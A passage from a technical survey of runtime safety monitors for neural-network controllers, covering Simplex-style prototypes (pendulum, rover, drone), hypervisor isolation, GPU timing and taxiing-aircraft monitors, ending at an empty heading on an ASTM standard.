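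Nesti and colleagues say that a stability guarantee requires this one-step-ahead check, but they left it out. They cite the tight limits on time and computing resources, and the margin between the ellipsoid and the true region. They also report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. The margin is a plausible defence, because a pole falling at 30 degrees per second moves only 0.12 degrees in the 4 milliseconds between commands. The argument about time is less convincing. Calculating the index takes 20 multiplications and never took longer than 0.4 microseconds, and a rough prediction from a linear model would need about as many multiplications.

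Even with the check, the guarantee would depend on how accurate the prediction was. Jäger and colleagues tested this on their robot, which has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path and makes a decision every 50 milliseconds. They made the untrusted controller steer the wrong way and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted.

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the monitor's own equations, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within the 1-metre limit, with a maximum deviation of 0.982 metres from the path. The real robot strayed by up to 11.44 metres with the same one-step prediction. With ten steps, it stayed within the limit when it had one safe controller, but sometimes went slightly over when the monitor could switch between two. Only a prediction of fifteen steps, or three-quarters of a second, kept it within the limit in every configuration.

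The monitor's equations left out effects such as wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Making the monitor look further ahead compensates for these effects, but it also makes the monitor intervene earlier, and nobody has proved that fifteen steps are always enough. Jäger and colleagues want to include the missing effects in the offline calculation so that engineers no longer have to find the number of steps by trial and error.

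They also let a network trained on a human driver's recorded commands steer the robot around an outdoor track. The monitor predicted twelve steps ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Three runs are too few to show that predicting twelve steps ahead is safe, but in these runs the monitor left the network in control most of the time.

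### How close the pendulum came to its deadline

The pendulum's monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and its control program every 4. Both run on the same processor core under a real-time operating system, and the monitor has the higher priority. When the monitor detects a problem, the safe controller's voltage reaches the motor at the next control step.

Nesti and colleagues timed 10,000 samples:

| Step | Longest measured time, in microseconds |
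|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 2.387 |
| Writing the state for the network | 3.693 |
| Reading the network's command | 3.179 |
| Calculating the instability index | 0.382 |
| Choosing the controller | 3.124 |
| Whole loop, including the network and communication | 3,975.657 |

The steps in the critical domain take almost no time, so nearly all the delay comes from the rich domain and the exchange with it. This delay varies widely. The fastest trip around the whole loop took 289 microseconds, and the slowest took almost fourteen times as long.

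The slowest trip met the 4-millisecond limit with only about 24 microseconds to spare, or 0.6 per cent of the period. At one sample per control period, 10,000 samples cover 40 seconds of operation, and a longer test could easily include a slower trip. A measured maximum cannot prove that the network always responds in time, because that requires an upper bound on the delay that holds for every possible combination of events on the chip.

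If the neural controller's output arrives late, the monitor, like the watchdog in the 2019 design, can switch to the safe controller for a while, and the pole should stay balanced. This works only if delays in the rich domain do not also slow down the critical domain, which depends on how well the hypervisor separates their use of shared cache and memory.

### The rover's speed zones

The rover drives a 20-metre course through a laboratory corridor, with one right turn, one left turn and a few obstacles. Its LiDAR provides new readings ten times a second. The critical domain discards readings from above the rover's height of half a metre and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side.

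The neural controller computes a forward speed and a turning speed from the three distances. It has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Nesti and colleagues trained it in simulated corridors by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the network to earn a higher score. The network gained points for progress and 300 more for reaching the end. It lost 100 points for a collision and one point at every step, so that it would not learn to stand still. It then drove the real rover without further training.

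The rover also has a camera, which separate software uses to find a QR code that marks the end of the course. The network does not use the camera's images.

The rover's monitor uses a safety envelope instead of a region of attraction. It compares the three distances with fixed limits, which divide the space around the rover into zones:

| Where the nearest obstacle is | What the safe controller does |
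|---|---|
| Outside all zones | Passes on the network's command |
| Outer zone | Limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second |
| Middle zone | Limits the speed to 1 metre per second |
| Inner zone | Stops the rover until a person allows the network to resume |

In the outer and middle zones, the safe controller changes only the rover's speed, and the network keeps steering. The safe controller takes full control only to stop the rover. The rover is therefore fail-safe, whereas the pendulum is fail-operational because its safe controller keeps the pole upright.

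The inner zone can be small because the outer zones slow the rover first. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a rover that has slowed from 3 metres per second to 1 needs only a ninth of the distance to stop. The corridor floor was slippery, and Nesti and colleagues set the speed limits by experiment. To test the zones ahead of the rover, they commanded it to drive towards a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 metres per second. It slowed in stages and stopped before the wall.

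The side zones are less well justified. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller because the corridor is only about 2 metres wide, and larger zones would have stopped the rover needlessly. They argue that this is safe because the network's output never exceeds 1 metre per second. But that limit is part of the neural controller, which is supposed to be untrusted in this architecture.

### A thrown box and a simulated attack

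In normal driving, the network never commands more than 1 metre per second, so only the stop can have an effect, not the two speed limits. Nesti and colleagues therefore created two dangerous situations.

In the first case, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, too close to drive around. The safe controller issued a stop command within the LiDAR's 100-millisecond cycle. At 1 metre per second, the rover travels 10 centimetres in that time before it starts to brake.

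In the second, an outside user sent a number over the internet to the rich domain, which doubled the network's speed commands, so they could reach 2 metres per second. The rover entered the outer zones in both turns and on the straight, where it began to weave. Nesti and colleagues think it weaved because the network had never driven that fast in training. The safe controller cut the speed each time, and the rover reached the end of the course without an emergency stop.

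The test shows that the safe controller can limit bad commands whatever their cause. The attack was mild, and Nesti and colleagues concede that it may not count as a proper cyberattack. They built the multiplier into the software themselves, and it left the rest of the rich domain intact. A real intruder might try to break through the hypervisor or overload the memory that both domains share. A harder test would also combine the two situations, with a box landing in front of the rover while it travels at 2 metres per second and needs four times the braking distance.

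Communication between the domains was fast enough for the rover. Nesti and colleagues sent a 64-byte message from the critical domain to the rich domain and back 10,000 times. More than 99 per cent of the round trips took 10 microseconds or less, which is at most one ten-thousandth of a 100-millisecond cycle. In 3,000 further measurements, sending the distances, running the network and receiving its command together always met the 100-millisecond deadline.

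These demonstrations cover only particular runs, so they cannot show how often the protection would fail. They do show that the switching, which the 2019 letter only proposed, works on physical machines.

### How the prototypes differ from the full design

The prototypes leave out several parts of the architecture that Biondi and colleagues proposed:

| Part | 2019 design | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
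| Neural controllers | Several different ones, with a vote | One small network | One small network |
| Hardware for the networks | Accelerators, such as graphics processors | Ordinary processor cores | Ordinary processor cores |
| Look-ahead simulator | Optional | None | None |
| Operating system of the critical domain | Real-time system | Real-time system | Reduced version of Linux |
| Monitor's sensors | Simple sensors available to both domains | The same two angle sensors as the network | The same LiDAR as the network |
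| Restoring a damaged virtual machine | Part of the recovery plan | Not tested | Not tested |

Each prototype ran only one network, so the experiments did not test voting or whether different networks would make different mistakes. The small networks also avoided a major timing problem. A network that interprets camera images usually needs an accelerator, and an accelerator's timing is harder to predict than a processor core's. Both boards contain reconfigurable circuits that could speed up a larger network, and Nesti and colleagues plan to use them.

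The rover's critical domain departs from the 2019 design, which would have left a high-performance sensor like the LiDAR to the rich domain. The monitor needs the LiDAR, so Nesti and colleagues moved it into the critical domain. Linux and ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software, came with it. They removed internet access and unnecessary services, which makes an attack harder. But anyone certifying the rover would now have to certify a version of Linux, which the division into domains was meant to avoid.

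The network and the monitor share the LiDAR, which creates a risk of common-cause failure. If the laser passes through a glass door, the network may steer towards the door, and the monitor will not stop the rover. Nesti and colleagues recorded no missed obstacles. They expect such errors to come mainly from a broken sensor or a deliberate attack on it, and they recommend a separate monitor for sensor faults. The pendulum has a similar weakness, since a stuck angle sensor would give the monitor and both controllers the same wrong angle.

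More fundamentally, the monitors in both prototypes can measure the danger directly. They don't have to handle a neural network overlooking something in an image, so the prototypes don't test the hardest problem in the 2019 proposal.

In future work, Nesti and colleagues plan to restore damaged virtual machines, using a program inside the virtual machines to detect anomalies and trigger the restoration. They also plan to test a physical vehicle safely in dangerous situations by feeding it sensor data from a virtual world. This virtual world would not replace the look-ahead simulator.

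### Dividing the devices and the cores

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture took a lot of work. Engineers need to know how to configure a hypervisor and use its tools, and two operating systems have to share the resources of one small computer.

The pendulum was the easier of the two. Its critical domain ran on one processor core with 256 megabytes of memory, which left three cores and 2 gigabytes for Linux and the network. Assigning the devices was simple because the critical domain controlled everything attached to the pendulum, but the team had to design a special circuit to read the angle sensors 16,000 times a second.

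The rover's LiDAR and internet link each required an Ethernet port, and its motors and camera each required a USB port. Both domains needed both kinds of connection, so the team gave each domain one port of each kind, which made the system harder to design, test and debug. The critical domain also needed two of the four cores, because it had to run Linux, ROS 2 and all the safety software. The team made several attempts before finding an allocation that worked.

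ROS 2 saved effort by providing ready-made drivers for the LiDAR and the motors, but it sometimes behaved unexpectedly, which the team attributes to its complicated code. The link between the domains was especially troublesome, and the team revised it several times before it was fast and reliable. On a machine as fast as the pendulum, even a reliable link can use a significant part of the 4 milliseconds available, so the team also had to time each task carefully.

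## Isolating and timing neural networks on a shared chip

Unlike the small networks on the pendulum and the rover, a camera network usually needs an accelerator, and on a small machine the accelerator shares memory with the safety functions. *Accelerating deep neural networks on heterogeneous computing platforms* (Cittadini, 2025) describes a platform for this case. Its rich domain runs Linux, and its critical domain runs FreeRTOS, a small real-time operating system.

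### A drone that follows what its camera detects

Cittadini and others built the platform into a quadcopter with a camera and two LiDARs. Its chip has four processor cores and programmable logic (an FPGA). CLARE, the hypervisor from the pendulum and the rover, assigns three cores to the rich domain and one to the critical domain. The rich domain detects objects with the widely used YOLOv3 network, tracks them from frame to frame and sends a target position to the critical domain. The critical domain stabilises the drone and uses the LiDARs to keep it a minimum distance from obstacles.

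The builders put the interfaces to the motors, radio, motion sensor and LiDARs into the programmable logic and assigned them to the critical domain. This let them add any connections the board lacked and avoid the rover's problems with ports. The network's accelerator is also in the programmable logic, but it is assigned to Linux.

They timed each step of the detection for 20 minutes:

| Step | Runs on | Shortest time | Longest time |
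|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the picture | Processor core | 24.47 ms | 31.84 ms |
| Running the network | Accelerator | 8.52 ms | 9.36 ms |
| Turning the output into object positions | Processor core | 27.43 ms | 35.53 ms |

The network was the fastest step, and its run time varied the least. Its longest run took 10 per cent longer than its shortest, compared with about 30 per cent for the ordinary code around it. The three cores worked on several pictures at once, which raised the rate from 16 to 27 pictures a second without reducing the delay for any single picture. A new result arrives about every 37 milliseconds, but it may describe a picture that is 77 milliseconds old.

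With three cores, Linux processed pictures at practically the same rate with and without the hypervisor. Giving Linux the fourth core, with no hypervisor, raised the average only from 27.5 to 29.6 pictures a second, close to the camera's limit of 30. During the three-core comparison, however, the builders kept the critical core from using the memory bus to measure the effect of the hypervisor alone. The comparison therefore did not measure how much the two domains delay each other when both are busy.

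### What a hypervisor divides

*Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (Martins and Pinto, 2023) compares four similar open-source hypervisors on the drone's type of board. By the time the system starts, such a hypervisor has tied each virtual processor to a physical core, given each virtual machine a fixed region of memory, and assigned each device to one virtual machine. If a program tries to access memory outside its region, the hardware blocks the access and alerts the hypervisor. Another hardware unit imposes the same limits on devices that access memory directly, such as accelerators.

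These barriers protect data, but programs on different cores can still slow each other down because the cores share the path to main memory and a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. In *H-MBR*, Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025) ran an image-processing program on one core of the same type of board while the other three cores wrote to memory continuously. The program took up to 2.3 times as long as it did alone.

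The drone could probably tolerate such a slowdown. Its flight-control step took at most 450 microseconds, so 2.3 times that would still use only about 1 of the 4 milliseconds available. Small programs may also avoid most of the interference. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) reports hardly any slowdown when a program's data fitted into its core's private caches. A critical domain that processed dense LiDAR scans or ran its own small network would handle more data and have less time to spare.

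A device sends an interrupt when it needs the processor to respond, and a timer sends one to start the next control step. Martins and Pinto found that interference can make interrupts take several orders of magnitude longer to reach a virtual machine.

### Dividing the cache

Cache partitioning keeps one domain from pushing another domain's data out of the cache. The software method, cache colouring, works because part of each memory address determines which row of the cache holds the data. On a board closely related to the drone's, the shared cache has 1,024 rows and each entry holds 64 bytes. A memory page of 4,096 bytes therefore covers 64 consecutive rows, and the rows form 16 groups, or colours. If the hypervisor gives each domain only pages of its own colours, the domains never compete for the same rows.

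Some newer chips do something similar in hardware by reserving some of the places in every row for each group of cores. Pradhan and colleagues tested both methods on two Rockchip processors and found that neither was consistently better.

Neither method completely removes the interference. In Martins and Pinto's tests, colouring alone slowed programs by up to 20 per cent, because it leaves each program less cache and rules out the large memory pages that speed up address lookups. Interference could still add a slowdown of up to 60 per cent, because cores with separate parts of the cache still compete for main memory.

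Cache partitioning can fail almost completely against some workloads. On one of the Rockchip chips, a neighbouring core that wrote long streams of data slowed an image-analysis program by a factor of 6.2. Reserving three-quarters of the cache for the program reduced this only to 6.1. The chip sends long streams of writes past the cache and straight to memory, so there was little interference in the cache for the partition to prevent. When Pradhan and colleagues turned that feature off, the program slowed by a factor of 2.2 without the partition and 1.72 with it.

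Nvidia's Orin, a common chip for robots and vehicles, has another cache level that users cannot partition in this way. In one test on Orin, giving the program a quarter or half of the lower cache made the slowdown worse than leaving the cache unpartitioned. Placing the two programs on different clusters of cores worked much better, since each cluster has its own lower cache. This gives designers with enough cores a simple reason to dedicate a whole cluster to the critical domain.

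### Rationing access to memory

Memory-bandwidth reservation limits how often a domain may use main memory. H-MBR, which Oliveira and colleagues built into the Bao hypervisor, works as follows:

1. The designer gives a virtual machine a budget of memory accesses and a period in which it may use them.
2. The hypervisor divides the budget among the machine's cores, equally or in shares that the designer sets.
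3. A hardware counter on each core counts the accesses.
4. If a core uses up its share, the counter raises an interrupt and the hypervisor makes the core wait.
5. At the end of the period, a timer restores the budget and the core resumes.

Oliveira and colleagues gave the noisy machine 100 accesses per period and varied the period:

| Period | Slowdown of the protected program | Processing time the noisy machine loses to the timer |
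|---|---|---|
| No limit | Up to 2.3 times | None |
| 1 microsecond | 1.78 times | 14.3 per cent |
| 10 microseconds | 1.45 times | Under 1 per cent |
| 1,000 microseconds | Almost none | Almost none |

The last setting protects well because it nearly cuts the noisy machine off from memory. If each access moves 64 bytes, reading one of the drone's prepared 512 by 256 pixel, three-colour pictures would take 61 milliseconds, and by then the camera would have taken another. Designers therefore have to choose between protecting the critical domain and supplying the network with data, and they need to know how much slowdown the critical domain can tolerate.

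H-MBR also counts only the accesses that processor cores make. Oliveira and colleagues leave graphics processors, FPGAs and AI accelerators to future work. On the drone, the budget would therefore not cover the accelerator's own reads and writes.

The gap matters more on newer chips. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured Nvidia's GB10, in which a processor and a powerful graphics processor share one memory. Typical robot tasks, such as mapping obstacles from LiDAR data, ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower while a language model ran on the graphics processor. The same tasks did not slow down on a server whose graphics processor has its own memory. Restricting the language model to 8 of the GB10's 48 computing units barely helped the robot tasks. The chip also has no counters for memory traffic and no way to limit it.

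Zhang and Ma calculate the memory traffic because there are no counters to measure it. A language model reads its weights from memory in a regular order, so they can estimate how many bytes each layer will move. Their scheduler divides the model into groups of layers, sets an allowance of graphics traffic for each urgent processor task, and pauses the model when the next group would exceed that allowance. The scheduler adjusts the allowance after each task finishes.

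Ripple was the only method tested that consistently kept missed deadlines within the 2 per cent target while meeting a vision model's deadlines. Missing 2 per cent of deadlines may be acceptable for a map that the robot soon updates, but the drone's flight control runs 250 times a second, so the same target would permit five missed steps every second.

### An urgent job behind a long one

Competition for memory is only one reason engineers struggle to state a worst-case time for a graphics processor. The processor also runs thousands of small pieces of work in parallel, and its maker controls most of the scheduling. The chip lowers its clock speed as it heats up, and neural network software normally finishes one job before starting the next.

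Suppose that a graphics processor has just started a 30-millisecond job, such as reading distant road signs, when an urgent job arrives to check for a pedestrian ahead. The urgent job needs 8 milliseconds and has a deadline of 20. It waits for the long job and finishes after

$$30 + 8 = 38 \text{ milliseconds,}$$

which is 18 milliseconds late, even though neither job ran slowly. Buttazzo (2024), in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems*, describes this problem, which engineers call priority inversion, as a serious obstacle to using neural networks in safety-critical systems.

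Now let the programmer cut the long job into six stages of 5 milliseconds and allow a switch after each one. In the worst case the urgent job arrives just as a stage begins, and it finishes after

$$5 + 8 = 13 \text{ milliseconds.}$$

The urgent job can wait at most $20 - 8 = 12$ milliseconds, so cutting the long job into two 15-millisecond halves would not be enough. Splitting it into shorter stages is also not enough if too many urgent jobs arrive together. If two arrive, the second could finish after $5 + 8 + 8 = 21$ milliseconds and miss its deadline.

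Buttazzo describes a scheduler built on this principle that uses LiDAR to find objects, crops them from the camera image and gives the nearest ones priority. Its network runs in stages and can give a rough answer early, trading accuracy for time. *DARIS* (2025), another such scheduler, divides ResNet, a common image network, into four stages. More stages would shorten the wait, but each stopping point can leave part of the graphics processor idle.

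A scheduler can also switch at a much finer level. According to *Hummingbird* (2026), 99.999 per cent of the small blocks of work in the neural networks it examined finish within 400 microseconds. The slower blocks could still matter in a safety-critical system. If a network started 10,000 blocks for each picture and the slow ones were spread evenly, there would be one about every ten pictures.

Engineers can avoid the queue by giving each network its own part of the graphics processor. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) compared Nvidia's methods for doing this in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. The strongest method divides both the computing units and the memory, but only certain chips support it, and the embedded Jetson Orin boards they tested do not. Those boards can use Green Contexts, which reserve computing units but leave the memory shared. The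 small Orin Nano has eight units and requires at least four for each part, so it can hold two separate networks but not the three diverse controllers of the earlier camera vehicle.

### Graphics processors and programmable logic

An FPGA lets engineers build the circuits for a network, so they control much more of its timing. The 10 per cent spread on the drone is an example, although the builders measured it without competing tasks and did not compare it with the same network on a graphics processor. The FPGA accelerator still reads pictures and weights from shared memory, so another domain can delay it.

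Predictable timing takes more work. An accelerator built for one network is fast, but engineers must rebuild it whenever the network changes. The drone uses a general accelerator that can run different networks. To fit YOLOv3 onto it, the builders had to convert the weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers and remove the less useful weights. Anyone who relies on safety tests of the original network would have to repeat them on the reduced one. A graphics processor can usually run a network as its developers trained it, with mature software, but it tends to use much more power.

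*Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recommends combining a graphics processor, which detects objects, with an FPGA, which handles work that needs regular timing. One small aircraft in the review uses an FPGA to read the sensors and stabilise the flight, and a graphics processor to recognise people's poses. This division seems sensible for a Simplex architecture because it puts the safe controller on the more predictable hardware, where a late network can't delay it.

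### Estimating the longest time from measurements

Engineers can calculate a strict upper bound on execution time from a detailed model of the program and the chip. They rarely have such a model for a graphics processor, so they measure many runs and estimate how much longer than the longest measured run a future run could take.

One method uses extreme-value statistics. Engineers divide the runs into blocks of, say, 1,000, note the longest time $M$ in each block, and fit a curve to these maxima. A common choice gives

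$$P(M > t) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(t-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ locates the typical maximum and $\beta$ describes how widely the maxima spread. With invented values of $\mu = 9.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$ milliseconds, the chance that a block contains a run longer than 10.2 milliseconds is about two in a billion. Nobody has to observe a billion blocks to get this number, which is the attraction of the method and also the reason to be careful with it.

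The estimate holds only if the tests resemble later use. Pradhan and colleagues' results show that a test can easily miss the worst conditions. On one chip, an object-tracking program slowed down by at most 14 per cent when its neighbour kept changing single bytes in memory, and by 59 per cent when the neighbour wrote long streams. A curve fitted to the first set of measurements would give a precise but badly wrong estimate for the second. Heat can also make a test unrepresentative. A chip tested for 20 minutes in a cool laboratory may never reach the temperature at which it slows down in a parked car in summer. Slow runs also cluster when the chip is that hot, although the simple form of the method treats them as independent.

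Engineers can claim much less without a fitted curve. Martín and colleagues searched for the highest rate at which a network finished every run on time, and confirmed each candidate rate with three batches of 1,000 runs. If none of $n$ independent runs is late, the true share of late runs is below roughly $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence, or one in 1,000 for 3,000 runs. At ten pictures a second, a network with that share of late runs would be late every 100 seconds on average, but would still pass the test about one time in 20.

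*DARIS* instead uses a running estimate, the sum of the longest recent time for each stage. The estimate follows changes in workload, which is useful for scheduling, but it rises only after a slow run.

### Setting the watchdog

An imperfect time bound is acceptable for a neural controller, because the safe controller takes over when a result is late. The critical domain has no such backup, so if interference delays the monitor or the safe controller, nothing else applies the brakes. Engineers therefore need their strongest timing evidence for the small programs in the critical domain, where it is also easiest to get.

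The network's time bound still determines how short the watchdog's timeout can be. In the example with the urgent job, a 20-millisecond watchdog would trigger whenever the urgent job had to wait for the whole long job, even though nothing had failed. With 5-millisecond stages, the urgent job would finish with 7 milliseconds to spare.

The drone's measurements allow a similar calculation for a continuous stream of results. If pictures enter every 37 milliseconds and take between 60.4 and 76.7 milliseconds to process, two successive results can be as far apart as

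$$37 + (76.7 - 60.4) \approx 53 \text{ milliseconds.}$$

A shorter limit would cause false alarms. If interference doubled the longest processing time, the gap could reach 130 milliseconds. A watchdog with that limit would let a drone flying at 5 metres per second travel 65 centimetres, instead of 27, before detecting that the results had stopped. As with Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, a limit just above the longest measured time leaves little room for a slower run.

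### What a hypervisor can detect

Linux also sends the drone's critical domain a short message, called a heartbeat, every 4 milliseconds, so that the drone can detect a Linux crash without waiting for the next result. Each heartbeat contains two time stamps. The first changes whenever the heartbeat program runs, and the second only when the tracking program has produced a new target. If the first stops changing, Linux has probably failed. If only the second stops, the fault is more likely in the camera or the tracking.

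The critical domain checks the heartbeat every 4 milliseconds and tolerates three checks without a change, so it should detect a crash within 8 to 12 milliseconds. To test this, the builders caused a fault in Linux while the drone was turning to follow a target. The backup controller took over after about 10 milliseconds and held the drone's heading. Without it, the drone would have followed its last command and kept spinning.

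An intruder is harder to detect than a crash, because the heartbeat program runs inside Linux. Someone who controls Linux can keep the heartbeats going. The hypervisor has to rely on signs that the intruder cannot suppress from inside:

| Event in the rich domain | Possible sign outside it |
|---|---|
| Linux crashes | Both time stamps stop |
| The tracking program hangs | Only the target's time stamp stops |
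| A program tries to access the critical domain's memory | The hardware blocks it and alerts the hypervisor |
| A program floods the memory with requests | Its cores keep using up their budgets |
| An intruder sends a believable but false target | None, unless the target breaks a safety limit |

The budgets also help against an intruder who cannot reach the motors but tries to delay flight control by flooding the memory. They limit the damage and reveal the attempt. A busy neural network may also use up its budget, so an exhausted budget alone would be a poor reason to shut Linux down and restore a clean copy.

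The fast hypervisors that Martins and Pinto describe let a virtual machine use its devices directly, and some let interrupts reach it without the hypervisor's involvement. This saves time, but the hypervisor does not inspect what Linux sends over its network connection. If the target is false, the drone relies on its two LiDARs, which point forwards and backwards. They may stop it from flying into a wall, but they cannot detect that it is following the wrong person.

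## Diverse monitors for an aircraft that taxis by camera

The position of an aircraft taxiing along a runway is easier to check than the drone's target. A neural network can estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, but satellite navigation, motion sensors and a conventional vision program can estimate it too. In 2020, Collins Aerospace presented a system, based on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, that uses these other sources to monitor the network. The company worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota as part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

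### Three more ways to find the centreline

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a neural network with more than two million parameters for taxiing by camera. It receives 360-by-200-pixel images from a camera on the wing and outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller uses both to steer.

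The design that Cofer presented adds three monitors, which estimate the cross-track error by traditional methods that engineers can verify:

| Monitor | How it estimates the cross-track error | When the system relies on it | Where its starting position comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation (GPS) | Adds up the measured velocity | First choice | The vision monitor resets it |
| Classical vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | GPS is unavailable or has the larger error | It needs none |
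| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration | Both others are unavailable | The better of the GPS and vision estimates |

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. Suppose the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 metres per second sideways. The estimated position is then wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 3 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor has to add up twice, from acceleration to velocity and from velocity to position, so a constant error $b$ in the acceleration grows to

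$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

after $t$ seconds. With $b = 0.02$ metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 1 metre after 10 seconds and by 36 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor can bridge a short gap, but it cannot guide an aircraft down a whole runway.

The vision monitor's error does not build up in this way, because each picture gives a fresh measurement. If vision is accurate to half a metre, it becomes more accurate than GPS after 10 seconds in this example, and a component called the monitor selector switches to it. The vision estimate also resets the GPS position. This gives GPS a good starting point if the painted line then disappears, although it cannot make GPS more accurate than vision at the moment of the reset.

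The resets also make the monitors less independent. If the vision program follows a tyre mark and reports high confidence, its error can spread to the GPS monitor and may then spread to the inertial one. The vision program and the network also depend on the same painted line. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses the hazards of the same taxiing function and lists hidden or invisible centreline markings as one cause of an aircraft leaving the side of the runway. If snow covers the line, the network may steer wrongly while the vision monitor has no line to detect and the GPS estimate drifts without resets.

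### Confidence as the basis for choosing

The selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, so a monitor whose error estimate is too low can be chosen over a more accurate one. Picking one estimate also ignores disagreement between the estimates, which is a useful warning. If GPS puts the aircraft 1 metre from the centreline and vision puts it 6 metres away, at least one of them is wrong, however confident both are.

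*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that checks confidence more closely. Its network locates features in the camera picture and predicts how uncertain each location is. The system then uses a check from GPS receivers, which compare signals from more satellites than they need. A single aircraft position should explain all the feature locations, so if even the best-fitting position leaves disagreements much larger than the predicted uncertainties, something is wrong. The check can expose one misplaced runway corner, but it can't detect an error that shifts all the corners consistently, such as finding the wrong runway, because the corners still agree with each other.

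### Slowing down before stopping

A second component, the contingency manager, turns the selected estimate into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Cofer requires the system to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily. Halting prevents the aircraft from running off the side, but may leave it in the way of the next aircraft to land.

The contingency manager considers both where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest. A simplified version of the calculation is

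$$e_{\text{stop}} = e + u + \frac{v^2}{2a}\sin\theta$$

where $e$ is the estimated cross-track error, $u$ the monitor's uncertainty, $v$ the speed, $a$ the braking deceleration and $\theta$ the heading error. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 9 metres of the centreline. It is 5 metres out, give or take 1 metre, and heads 3 degrees further out at 10 metres per second. With gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared it needs 50 metres to stop and drifts another 2.6 metres sideways, so it would stop at most 8.6 metres out. The contingency manager has little margin left and must act.

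The aircraft can begin by slowing to 5 metres per second, which uses 37.5 of the 50 metres it needs to stop. If the network is still steering wrongly, the aircraft can brake to a halt in the remaining 12.5 metres, stopping where an immediate halt would have left it. If the network has corrected its course by then, the aircraft can carry on. Slowing first therefore does not reduce safety, as long as the system decides promptly whether to finish the stop.

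Cofer says waiting may help because the network may improve its estimate and the monitor's uncertainty may fall. Whether the uncertainty falls depends on which monitor is in use. A clearer view of the line makes the vision estimate more certain, but the inertial estimate gets worse every second. An aircraft with only its inertial monitor left gains little by continuing slowly, so halting is probably better.

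A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. Collins uses this confidence monitor to help decide when the aircraft can resume after a temporary slow or halt command, while the position monitors guard against it leaving the runway. This role suits a detector that will sometimes be wrong, because the position monitors can still intervene if it accepts an unfamiliar image, and rejecting a familiar one makes the aircraft wait longer than necessary.

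### Networks trained at the wrong time of day

To test the protection, Collins ran its deliberately poorly trained morning network at four in the afternoon, first without the monitors and then with them. In the second run, the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins also trained a network only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. The contingency manager slowed or halted the aircraft based on the predicted cross-track error, and the aircraft again stayed safe.

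Cofer's presentation doesn't give the number of runs, the distances from the centreline or the number of unnecessary stops. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes the work as a demonstration. The work is good evidence that the parts can work together when the network is at fault, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would fail or how many stops the slow command prevents. The two tests put the fault only in the network, so they didn't cover the hardest case, which would be a fault in the network and a monitor at once.

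Other experiments confirm that an unprotected taxiing network can fail badly. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched a flight simulator for conditions that made an experimental Boeing network fail. They varied six quantities, including the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and direction. Boeing did not tell the researchers at Berkeley which pictures it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. In some of the conditions they found, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and in some it left the runway.

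Fremont and colleagues then used the failures to retrain the network. With the same number of training pictures and the same training settings, the new network performed better and no longer failed in several of the ways they had found. Choosing better pictures therefore leaves fewer failures for the monitors to catch, but it cannot remove failures that the search did not find.

The Collins team's next task was avoiding other aircraft in flight, where it could not rely on stopping the aircraft. Its plan included a conventional avoidance function to take over from the network. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* mentions a later flight demonstration.

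### What the team proved

The monitor selector and the contingency manager are small programs that make discrete choices, so they suit formal methods. The team wrote exact specifications for both, then used synthesis to derive programs and proofs that the programs meet those specifications. A specification might, for example, require the program to select vision when GPS is unavailable and vision is available. A programmer writing such logic by hand can easily forget a combination of conditions, such as both monitors returning at the same instant. A synthesized program always follows its specification, although the specification may be wrong.

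The team also used AGREE, a tool that checks contracts between components. Each contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. For the taxiing aircraft, a monitor might guarantee that its estimate $\hat e$ differs from the true cross-track error $e$ by at most $u$. The contingency manager might guarantee that it lets the aircraft continue only if $|\hat e| + u \le L$, where $L$ is the permitted distance. Together these give

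$$|e| \le |\hat e| + u \le L$$

so the aircraft is within its limit. A third tool, Resolute, assembled an argument for the safety of the whole system from a model of its architecture.

All of this reasoning depends on the monitor's guarantee, which is a claim about sensors and the world. If the vision program follows the tyre mark, its true error may be 5 metres when $u$ is half a metre. The selector and the contingency manager would still meet their specifications, and the aircraft could still leave the runway. The system also relies on braking profiles, a runway database and a camera calibration. On a wet runway that halves the deceleration, the aircraft in the earlier example would drift 5.2 metres before stopping instead of 2.6, and end up outside its limit.

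### The ASTM standard

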